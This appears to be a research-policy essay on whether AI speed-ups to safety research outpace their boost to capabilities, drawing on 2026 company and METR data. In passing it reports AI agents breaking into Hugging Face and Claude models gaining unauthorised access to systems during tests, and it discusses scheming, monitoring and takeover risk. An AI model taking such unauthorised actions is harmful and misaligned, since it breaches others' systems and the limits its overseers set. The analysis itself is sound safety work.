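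Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this badly underestimated ChatGPT's impact. He attributed most of its success to RLHF and estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano gave more weight to the free chat interface and how far AI had already advanced without the public noticing. He expected people to notice by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

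Habryka and Christiano were closer than they first appeared. Using a very broad definition, Habryka estimated total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was 2% to 5% of it. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that an increase of that size would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. He thought advanced AI would have been delayed by one to four weeks if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka still expected more harm, because he thought this money was probably three to five times as effective at advancing AI as the average dollar in his total. That multiplier would turn Christiano's one or two weeks into three to ten.

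Commenters looked for evidence of how much RLHF itself had contributed. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, and had trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. However, OpenAI may have changed other things, such as the training data. Both models also relied on human ratings, so the comparison is a better test of reinforcement learning than of human feedback.

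Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as evidence that RLHF mattered more. An outside observer had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, though nobody in the discussion knew exactly how Microsoft had trained it. Habryka considered Sydney commercially unviable. If the guess was right, RLHF, a safety technique, had made a product succeed that would otherwise have failed.

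Christiano defended his work on RLHF by arguing that somebody else would have developed it anyway. One commenter objected that, if so, developing it for safety's sake achieved nothing for safety either. Christiano replied that doing things sooner matters a lot, and that most work in science and engineering has this kind of effect. He was right, but this applies to the harm as well. A safety group should therefore make the same assumption about whether somebody else would have built its tool when it estimates the benefit and the harm. If a company would have released the same tool six months later, both come mostly from those six months.

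RLHF supports the share-of-the-field argument only in part. A few safety researchers probably didn't bring advanced AI forward by years, and even Habryka's larger estimate doesn't imply that they did. But RLHF may have sped up AI more than their share of the labour would suggest, because it helped a product that attracted money. All these figures are guesses by people with a stake in the dispute. Whether early RLHF was worth the loss of a few weeks depends on how much it improved later alignment research, and on whether companies would have learned the same lessons in time without it.

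### Do small accelerations compound?

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes Christiano's claim that the harm was small. It argues that a little extra progress early in an exponential process leads to a lot more later, and that if every alignment researcher dismisses their own contribution as small, the contributions soon add up. It also disputes that somebody else would have found RLHF soon, arguing that before ChatGPT few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little market pressure, so an obvious idea could go unused for a long time.

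A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind answered that exponential growth doesn't increase the *time* lost. Suppose capability *C* grows according to *dC/dt* = *kC* and doubles every year. A project that raises *C* by 1% makes every later level arrive ln(1.01)/*k* earlier, or about five days. The loss is the same whether the project comes ten years or one year before dangerous systems.

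A hyperbolic model supports the post's claim, as another commenter suggested it might. If capability *C* grows as *dC/dt* = *kC*², the time left before it becomes infinite is 1/(*kC*), so a 1% rise in *C* shortens that time by about 1%. This is about 36 days if ten years are left, but less than four days if one year is left. Growth would look more like this if the loop in which AI speeds up AI research could sustain itself, but Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate is that it can't yet.

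Small speed-ups to capabilities research do add up. If a hundred teams each bring capabilities forward by five days, together they bring them forward by well over a year. This is a reason to calculate the harm instead of calling it negligible, but it doesn't show that the harm is greater than the benefit, because the teams' benefits add up too.

The post also argues for a higher standard of evidence, because capabilities work brings money and prestige, and a single group can go ahead without anyone else's agreement. Some commenters doubted that these incentives affect alignment researchers much, since their friends and colleagues often disapprove of capabilities work.

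Nate Soares has a similar worry. He wrote his toy model of serial research in reply to an argument he occasionally hears, that a project is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capabilities. He thinks most such projects do more harm than good. He also expects excited people on the brink of dangerous AI to convince themselves that going ahead is fine. A commenter on his post added that the benefits of differential progress mostly lie in the future and are hard to estimate, so people can reach almost any conclusion and will tend to favour their own project. Estimates of *s* and *b* in this report's formula could be biased in the same way, so people who build a tool should write down their guesses before release and ask someone with nothing to gain from the project to make separate ones.

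### Four interventions compared

The next table applies the formula to four kinds of help, each of which makes safety researchers 1.5 times as fast. The numbers are illustrative. The main case uses *a* = 0.4, at the top of the range estimated earlier, and *b* = 0.5. The last two columns change one of these values at a time.

| Intervention | *s* | Time left | Total safety progress, main case | With *a* = 0.15 | With *b* = 0.1 |
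|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private coaching for safety researchers | 0 | No change | +22% | +22% | +4% |
| Specialised open tool | 0.5 | −8% | +13% | +19% | −4% |
| General research tool | 1 | −15% | +4% | +15% | −11% |
| General AI research agent that companies adopt first | 1.5 | −22% | −4% | +12% | −18% |

Private coaching comes out best because nobody outside safety gets it. Its *s* should be close to zero, though not exactly zero, since coaches take other clients and researchers change jobs. But few people would expect coaching alone to produce the assumed speed-up, which is to make an entire field 1.5 times as fast.

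The specialised tool might help people examine a model's internal workings. Its assumed *s* of 0.5 is probably too high for most such tools. For capabilities research to speed up that much, about 45% of capabilities labour would have to gain as much as safety researchers do. An open tool that capabilities researchers rarely need could therefore do nearly as well as coaching, and it can reach every safety group without anyone finding and training more coaches.

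The experiment tool from the opening example is a general research tool. Its 4% gain is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the inputs, so its makers couldn't know whether it helps. They could be more confident that it reduces the calendar time available. If *a* is nearer 0.15, the tool looks clearly worthwhile for research.

Suppose the AI agent makes its users twice as fast. If half of safety researchers use it, their field goes 1.5 times as fast. If companies extend it to about 84% of capabilities labour, capabilities research goes 1.84 times as fast, which gives an *s* of 1.5. This is above the main case's break-even point of *b*/*a*, or 1.25, so an agent adopted this way does harm in the main case. It does not if hardware limits capabilities as much as the central guess suggests.

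The last column shows that even the specialised tool, with its low *s*, does slight harm if safety researchers turn very little of their extra speed into useful progress. They would gain more from work that raises *b*, such as building a test for an important assumption.

### Early access for safety teams

A company could let safety researchers use a new model before anyone else. Suppose the best agent stays the best for a year and safety teams get it three months before capabilities researchers do. Capabilities researchers then have it for nine of the twelve months, which lowers *s* by roughly a quarter, from 1.5 to about 1.1. In the main case above, this turns a 4% loss into a gain of about 2%.

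A company that withholds a model from its capabilities researchers delays its own research while competitors use whatever they have, and it can hardly keep the model from the people building it. Outside safety groups would have to protect a model that might be dangerous, or use it on the company's machines, but without access they fall further behind. OpenAI says that alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute is often difficult for independent researchers to explore.

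OpenAI briefly gave safety work priority in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI paused much of its research and began moving it into more secure computing environments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that safety and alignment work was first in line to move, while a significant number of other workloads involving its new Astra model stayed paused. For those weeks, some safety researchers could use the model when many of their colleagues couldn't. The priority ends once all the work has moved.

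### Reserved compute

Safety researchers who work faster need chips to run their extra experiments, so reserving chips for them would help them make use of the speed-up. Doing this mostly raises *b*. It also slows capabilities research if the chips would otherwise have been used there.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks where extra compute for safety research should come from. The reference case gives capabilities research 50% of a company's compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. In the main scenario, the pace of capabilities research is proportional to the square root of its compute. Moving five percentage points from capabilities to safety would therefore double safety's share and slow capabilities research by only about 5%. By the same rule, a company would have to move about 14 of the 50 points away from capabilities research to cancel out the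 effect of the general research tool above.

Taking chips from customers doesn't change the pace of capabilities research. In Gan's main scenario, taking them early, at a loss of 11.5% of customer services, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting probability is 25%, it falls to 14%. Also cutting capabilities research would lower the 51% and 14% by less than one percentage point.

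Whether it is better to take chips from customers or from capabilities research depends largely on whether customers can use the research chips as soon as that research is finished. If they can, delaying the research would hurt customers a lot, so it is better to take chips from customers now. If they can't, capabilities research should give up some chips too. The balance also changes when capabilities research uses more than about 64% of compute, because a given cut then delays the research less. Gan cites one laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Some of that may not have been capabilities research, so the figure at most suggests that the laboratory was above 64%.

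Companies would also have to agree on what counts as safety research. Gan notes that outsiders can tell training from serving customers more easily than safety research from capabilities research. RLHF, for example, might have qualified for chips reserved for safety research and then helped sell a product. In the model, people lose little by adopting a fixed rule before they know how safety research works, unless safety research also advances capabilities.

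Past promises are another reason for caution. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. Fortune (2024) reported that a lack of compute had held back the more ambitious ideas of the team doing this work. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute, and five people familiar with its work supported his account.

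Anthropic has since published an estimate that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute in one week of July (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). In Gan's reference case, safety takes about 9% of what goes to research (5 of 55 points). The week may not be typical, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety.

### Limited publication

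A group can share a tool or result with a few trusted teams and keep it from everyone else. That lowers *s*, but fewer people can then find mistakes in the work or build on it, so *b* may fall too. Suppose *b* is 0.5 when the work is shared openly, and secrecy cuts *s* from 0.5 to 0.1. If *a* = 0.4, secrecy is worthwhile only if *b* stays above 0.34. If *a* = 0.15, *b* must stay above 0.44, so it can fall only slightly. Restricting a tool to a few teams also excludes safety researchers at other organisations.

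Some safety results don't need to be kept private. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that some safety advances give a company very little competitive edge, and compares sharing them to Boeing and Airbus sharing aviation safety information. Publishing a method for checking whether a model is sabotaging its task may be mostly good, but a training method that makes agents more reliable at long tasks deserves more thought before publication.

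Safety researchers can partly test whether their work is also useful to capabilities researchers. Ren and colleagues recommend that people who publish safety benchmarks report how closely scores correlate with general capability. But a low correlation doesn't prove that a method has no commercial use.

Soares advises researchers in both unusual and mainstream areas to think before publishing. Unusual work probably won't bring dangerous AI closer, but if it does, it may do so by a lot. Mainstream work is more likely to bring it slightly closer, and someone else would often have had the same idea a few months later.

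### Skills that matter more for alignment

Developers could also try to improve the skills that safety research needs. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers what it would take to hand nearly all safety research and strategic decisions over to AI systems. The systems would have to be good at messy conceptual work, foreseeing safety problems and making decisions when feedback is poor. The post proposes improving these abilities relative to general capability, then handing over the work to systems only slightly more capable than the minimum needed, because weaker systems are less likely to be scheming and easier for people to check. It also predicts that this kind of research will depend more on thinking and less on compute than capabilities research does, in which case abundant AI labour would favour safety.

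Wei Dai has suggested that an AI good enough at strategy might recognise that building a more powerful successor is too dangerous and help people arrange a pause. He warns that a misaligned AI could use the same strategic skill to take over.

Sceptics doubt that skills developed for safety research will help only safety researchers. An assistant that reasons well about messy problems would also help someone planning a data centre. Training one skill can also improve another, as when training on logic puzzles raised scores on unrelated mathematics tests. Chain-of-thought prompting looked like a modest way to get better answers before it led to today's reasoning models.

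Skill may also be the wrong thing to work on first. A brilliant AI philosopher that flatters its users can't safely take over alignment research, and developers will probably improve general reasoning whatever safety researchers do. Safety researchers would then do better to work on honesty and flattery. Some arguments for working on skill first also depend on companies having neglected these skills so badly that a small group can easily improve them. If that's true, the group might also give the companies an advance they had missed.

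### What companies did and promised in 2026

In February, Business Today (2026) reported that OpenAI would give $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK's AI Security Institute. A grant like this pays safety researchers directly, so little of it should reach capabilities research at first. The grant alone doesn't give them the frontier models and compute that OpenAI says much of the work requires.

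After security failures, OpenAI gave safety work priority and expanded its monitoring of powerful models. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors, which leaves less for capabilities research. OpenAI also promised to keep investing heavily in alignment research but did not commit to a minimum share of its compute.

After Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August 2026. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that the company seconded 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. This reverses the usual movement of staff from safety into products, at least while the secondments last. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy, and says many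 of them will need company-wide effort. In a later account of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that alignment and security have to mature faster than capabilities advance, and that this is one reason it supports a coordinated, verifiable slowdown.

Some people want such statements to include a number. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time a model reaches 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169. The pseudonymous author took the 25% from nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of capital costs, and admits that it is too little for systems that powerful, but intends it to set a precedent for stricter limits. By the estimate for July, Anthropic would have to raise safety's share of its research compute about fourfold to reach 25%,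 and research compute is only part of its total.

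## Telling a hardware-paced world from an effort-paced one

The range of 0.05 to 0.4 for *a* came from budgets, formulas and guesses about hypothetical companies. Since 2025, laboratories have come close to testing this range directly by giving their researchers AI agents, which now write most of the code. Anyone with the right records can check whether capabilities then began to improve faster.

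### What to expect in each world

| Observation | Hardware-paced world | Effort-paced world |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's staff get faster | Its models keep improving at the old rate, as long as its stock of chips grows at the old rate | Its models improve faster within months |
| A laboratory has good researchers but few chips | It falls behind roughly in line with its shortage of chips | It stays near the frontier |
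| A laboratory adds chips but no staff | Progress speeds up almost in proportion | Progress hardly changes, and the extra chips go to low-value experiments |
| A laboratory adds staff but no chips | The queue of untested ideas gets longer | Progress speeds up until people start duplicating each other's work |

Adding only chips or only staff would give the clearest answer, but laboratories rarely do that. They buy chips, hire people and give staff better AI agents in the same few months. The position of a laboratory with few chips is also easy to misread, because it can stay close behind by learning from published papers or training on a rival's outputs, even if only chips advance the frontier.

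### Faster staff, steady public trend

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same task of making a small AI model's training code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Models improved less at choosing what to do next. Anthropic compared the researcher's next step with a model's at 129 moments when the researcher had gone down a wrong path. The best model's suggestion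 beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an Anthropic index that covers the whole research process. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) says the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its records and had Claude rate them, so the index depends partly on Claude's rating of its own contribution.

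OpenAI's measurements are similar. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, estimates that agents did 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday by mid-August. Experiments per researcher reached a record that month, but the company's supply of chips had also grown a lot. A later update, also called *Research acceleration*, estimates that agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

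The public trend in capabilities showed no matching jump. Epoch AI's index had risen by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, and Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate was 14. In April 2026 Anthropic described its own speed-up as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling", as quoted by METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) in a note on the company's code output. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. Up to that point, the record looked much as it would in a hardware-paced world.

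### METR's assessment of Anthropic

That changed in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data and interviewing its researchers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main conclusion is that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

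The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

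Anthropic's statement from April is therefore out of date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thinks the models Anthropic had in mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says the private version of the August report expressed less confidence than the public one. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a figure above two as plausible.

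Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The public estimate also depends on METR's method. Bot Mutiny gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. One explanation METR offers is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

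The timing is also awkward for the claim that AI is the cause. Kwa reports that code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. But scores began improving faster in October 2025, before most of that rise. METR accepts that other causes probably contributed at first. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasons that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. The case for AI as the cause therefore depends on what happened during 2026, the period the public can see least of.

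### What this implies for *a*

If METR is right, its figures give a rough value for *a*. If the total pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, and *a* is ln 1.8 divided by the natural logarithm of the researchers' speedup. In a company poll in March, the median Anthropic researcher claimed about 4 times their output without AI. In METR's informal polls, users of the best internal model claimed about 12 times on average.

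| Pace of progress, relative to before | Part due to AI | *a* if researchers became 4 times as fast | *a* if they became 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 2 times | 1.8 times | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 0.69 | 0.38 |

METR's central estimate gives an *a* between 0.24 and 0.42, higher than the earlier central guess of 0.15, though 0.15 still fits if the true acceleration was near 1.3. If people exaggerate how much AI helps them, as programmers did in METR's 2025 trial, *a* is higher than the values in the last column. An *a* of 0.8 still looks too high, because staff who really were 12 times as fast would then make progress about seven times as fast.

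Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the pace of progress to the speed of researchers. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If the overall pace of progress has doubled while training compute grows at its old rate, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, she uses 2 to 3 times. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must have risen by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because good ideas run out sooner when people work faster.

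Cotra notes that 10 is surprisingly close to the 12 that staff report. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because she derived her figure from an assumed labour share. If she had assumed a larger share, a much smaller speed-up would have been enough to double progress.

### Few chips, more chips, more people

Laboratories with few chips have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* compares models on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503, Alibaba's 1,449 and DeepSeek's 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

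Chinese companies have much less access to advanced chips, so a lead this small suggests that effort matters a lot. But they can copy the leaders, and votes on chat answers are a poor measure of performance on the long, difficult tasks where METR found acceleration. The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, also grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. That could mean chips matter more than before, or that leading laboratories now keep better ideas to themselves.

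OpenAI's move to more secure computing environments provides some evidence about how scarce chips are. In the week after the company restricted work on Astra on 7 August 2026, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run, as you would expect if a shortage of chips were holding them back. But nobody measured how valuable those experiments were, and people would also find uses for idle chips in an effort-paced world.

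OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's compute and 40% of its headcount. If those losses are equally bad, and the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 1, compute has a weight of about 0.59 and labour about 0.41. This labour weight is a little higher than the one-third share that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

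The answer about headcount is also hard to reconcile with the claims of large speed-ups. A tool that makes everyone 12 times as fast should be worth giving up eleven twelfths (92%) of the staff. Giving up 40% corresponds to a tool that makes people 1.67 times as fast. The comparison is imperfect, because the two figures come from different companies and few people would happily vote most of their colleagues off a project. Even so, asking people what they would trade for a tool may produce a more sober answer than asking how productive it makes them.

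Anthropic's reason for the redactions also suggests an effort-paced world. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports co-founder Sam McCandlish's statement that revealing what drives the speed-up risks giving others a roadmap to go faster. A roadmap would help competitors little if only chips mattered. McCandlish acknowledges that the company also has a commercial reason to keep its methods secret.

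### Four ways to read the record

If hardware sets the pace, Epoch AI's index kept its slope because the supply of chips kept growing as before. METR's finding is hard to fit into this account, but one possible explanation is that laboratories made quick gains by moving chips into reinforcement learning, a previously neglected kind of training, and they can make that shift only once. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noted that the length of task AI models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, and forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending.

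Total training compute could have grown at its old rate while more of it shifted into reinforcement learning, so METR's confidence about compute doesn't rule out that shift as the cause of the acceleration. A monthly record of how a laboratory divides its chips would help test this. If the shift was the cause, progress should slow when reinforcement learning's share of compute stops growing, even if agents keep improving.

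Another possibility is that coding was never the bottleneck. The Next Web reports that human review of code has become the constraint at Anthropic. OpenAI found that high-level planning makes up only a tiny fraction of what its agents write, and the *Technical primer* published in November by the UK's AI Security Institute says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. If those are the slow steps, eight times as much code may add little to research progress.

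Kwa has a good argument against the extreme version. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each unit of code is useful only alongside a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instantaneous, they could at most double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code. They actually produced eight times as much, so either coding can replace some other work, or most of the extra code is nearly worthless.

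Kwa thinks agents may use more lines to do the same thing, and that some of the code goes into low-value "Cadillac tasks". His central estimate is still that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, although others at METR disagree. The best way to settle this would be to record how many days each project spent waiting for code, chips, review or a decision. If coding wasn't the bottleneck, projects will take as long as before even though they spend less time waiting for code.

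Ideas may also be getting harder to find, so that a one-off speed-up wears off. Suppose algorithms normally improve threefold a year, and doubling research effort gives a one-time doubling of algorithmic efficiency. If a tool suddenly doubles the pace of algorithmic progress and then stops getting better, the pace is about 40% above normal after six months and 20% above after a year. The public trend could therefore look steady even after a real speed-up, if most of it had worn off.

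At Anthropic, the faster pace seems to have lasted a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's report as finding no strong diminishing returns. But agents also kept improving during that year, and the speed-up that staff reported doubled within a few months, which could have made up for harder problems. Laboratories could check whether ideas are getting harder to find or work is only waiting for chips by tracking the hours of work and the compute behind each successive improvement of the same size. Both should rise if ideas are getting harder to find, but the hours shouldn't rise much if the wait for chips is the only cause.

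The last reading is that the effect was delayed. An idea that a researcher tests in March may enter a training run in June and reach the public in October. Epoch AI's index can include only models that outsiders can test, whereas METR also saw scores for three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. METR's report strengthened this reading the most, because a delay explains how the public trend could look steady while the internal one became steeper. If this reading is right, the public index should rise faster than 15 points a year as those models or comparable ones come out.

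Anthropic's scores started rising faster before most of the increase in code. A delay between the extra code and its effect on scores can't explain that, so something else probably contributed in late 2025. To test for a delay, a laboratory could record when each improvement was first proposed and when it reached a released model, then check whether the improvements behind the faster rise were proposed before or after agents became common.

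### Wehner's ranking of research areas

The effect of a speed-up also depends on how quickly safety research responds. Jan Wehner describes two scenarios. In the first, AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast in 2030, but alignment research is held back by the need for new concepts and gets a large speed-up only in 2032. In the second, AI helps with many kinds of research in 2030, but capabilities progress hardly changes because it depends on scaling up compute. Safety researchers then solve key problems before AI can significantly accelerate capabilities research in 2032. The first scenario is close to an effort-paced world and the second to a hardware-paced one, but they also make opposite assumptions about how soon AI speeds up safety research.

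To judge which is more likely, Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors. A higher score means AI can speed up the area more easily. Safety averaged 5.21 and capabilities 6.45. The table shows how much each factor contributes to the gap, using his weights.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Weighted points added to capabilities' lead |
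|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +10.2 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +3.2 |
| Little risk from scheming AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +3.0 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +2.6 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.7 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.05 |
| Low dependence on compute | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −9.1 |

The points add up to about 10.7, and dividing by the total weight of 8.6 gives the gap of 1.24. Safety's lower dependence on compute nearly cancels its weaker feedback, so most of the remaining lead comes from smaller factors. For safety to come out ahead, the weight on compute would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4, more than twice the weight on feedback.

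Whether 5.4 is reasonable depends on how strongly chips limit capabilities research, so someone convinced that the world is hardware-paced might accept it. But a weighted sum describes a bottleneck poorly, because it lets alignment theory's perfect 10 for needing little compute make up for much of its 1.38 for feedback. Spare chips won't help a theorist who can't tell whether an idea is right. Averaging the logarithms of the scores instead gives very low scores more influence and widens the gap to about 4.6 against 6.2.

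The scores for individual areas are more mixed than the averages. Pre-training research scores 5.37, below the study of models' inner workings (5.53), methods for containing untrustworthy AI (5.78) and tests for dangerous abilities (5.93). Pre-training research gets excellent feedback, but it needs so many chips that extra labour helps less. The highest scores are for the software that lets a model use tools (7.35) and for more efficient training and inference (7.09). If most new capability comes from bigger and better pre-training, Wehner's scores suggest that parts of safety research would speed up first.

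The scores combine Wehner's own judgements with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with his ratings weighted 5 to 3 against the models' combined ratings. He spent about a week on them and asks readers to take the result lightly. One commenter thought he had misjudged how task length will affect capabilities research, because as AI systems take on work that lasts weeks, testing whether a new system is better will also take weeks, while many safety experiments can stay short. That would weaken capabilities research's feedback advantage, which is the largest factor in its lead.

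Anthropic's figures give some support to the view that safety depends less on chips. In the July week when safety research used 6% of all research compute, it used about 12% of the compute for research done by AI, according to Mint. Safety researchers seem to use agents more than their share of the chips would suggest. But they may also do fewer large training runs, which would produce the same figures.

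### Experiments that could settle it

A laboratory could run the cleanest test on its own teams. It could randomly give half of them twice as many chips for three months and, in a separate draw, give half of them the newest agents. A pilot beforehand would measure how much faster those agents make people. The outcome should be the total compute saved by methods that a separate group confirms still work in a larger run. The table shows what to expect if the agents make people twice as fast and the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips is 1. Labour has a weight of 0.1 in the hardware-paced column and 0.8 in the effort-paced column.

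| What the team gets | Progress in a hardware-paced world | Progress in an effort-paced world |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the chips | 1.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Twice the speed | 1.07 times | 1.74 times |
| Both | 2 times | 2 times |

Teams differ a lot, but the two predictions are far enough apart that a test could distinguish them. Suppose one team's progress typically differs from another's by a factor of 1.8 for reasons unrelated to the test. With forty teams, the predictions for extra speed would be about 2.6 standard errors apart. The laboratory would have to stop teams from sharing chips or results during the test, and managers may not like assigning a large allocation at random.

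The laboratory could also learn something by giving randomly chosen teams access to a new internal model six weeks before the others. In a hardware-paced world, the early teams would write more code and wait longer for chips but confirm hardly any more improvements, whereas in an effort-paced world they would confirm noticeably more. Six weeks is too short for the difference to show up in a released model, so the laboratory would have to judge by experiments.

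New data centres provide a way to tell the two worlds apart without a lottery. If a large batch of chips comes into use on a known date and staff numbers barely change, confirmed improvements should rise within weeks in a hardware-paced world. In an effort-paced world, researchers would take months to find good uses for the chips. A delivery delay provides the same test in reverse. Construction schedules slip for reasons unrelated to research, so the timing is fairly close to random.

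Funders can't reassign a company's chips, but many more people apply for grants than they can support, so a funder could draw lots among good applicants. Some would get computing time, and others would get a research engineer or a budget for AI agents, at equal cost. Independent reviewers who didn't know who had received what would later judge which results they would rely on. Capabilities groups should gain more from computing time in a hardware-paced world and more from the engineer or the agents in an effort-paced one.

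The same lottery among safety groups would test Wehner's scores. If safety research is short of labour rather than chips, groups given an engineer or agents should produce more reliable results than groups given extra computing time. If the main obstacle is weak feedback, neither grant will help much, and a third set of groups, given money to build better tests, should do best. A rougher check is possible at OpenAI, where the recorded effort of safety and alignment researchers grew by 77% between January and September 2026. Outside experts could judge whether the number of results they trust grew nearly as much.

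Funders could also take methods that academic groups found with few chips and pay to test each one in a run a thousand times larger. In an effort-paced world, many of the gains should hold at that scale. If most disappear, faster thinking can do less to replace big experiments.

Companies could make the existing record much more useful without revealing their methods. Each month they could give an outside auditor four figures, each indexed to 100 at the start of 2024: compute used for experiments, hours worked by researchers, hours worked by agents, and the rate at which their best internal model is improving. A few years of these figures from several companies would show whether progress follows compute or labour when the two grow at different rates. McCandlish says Anthropic will publish an analysis of its own pace, which would be a natural place to start.
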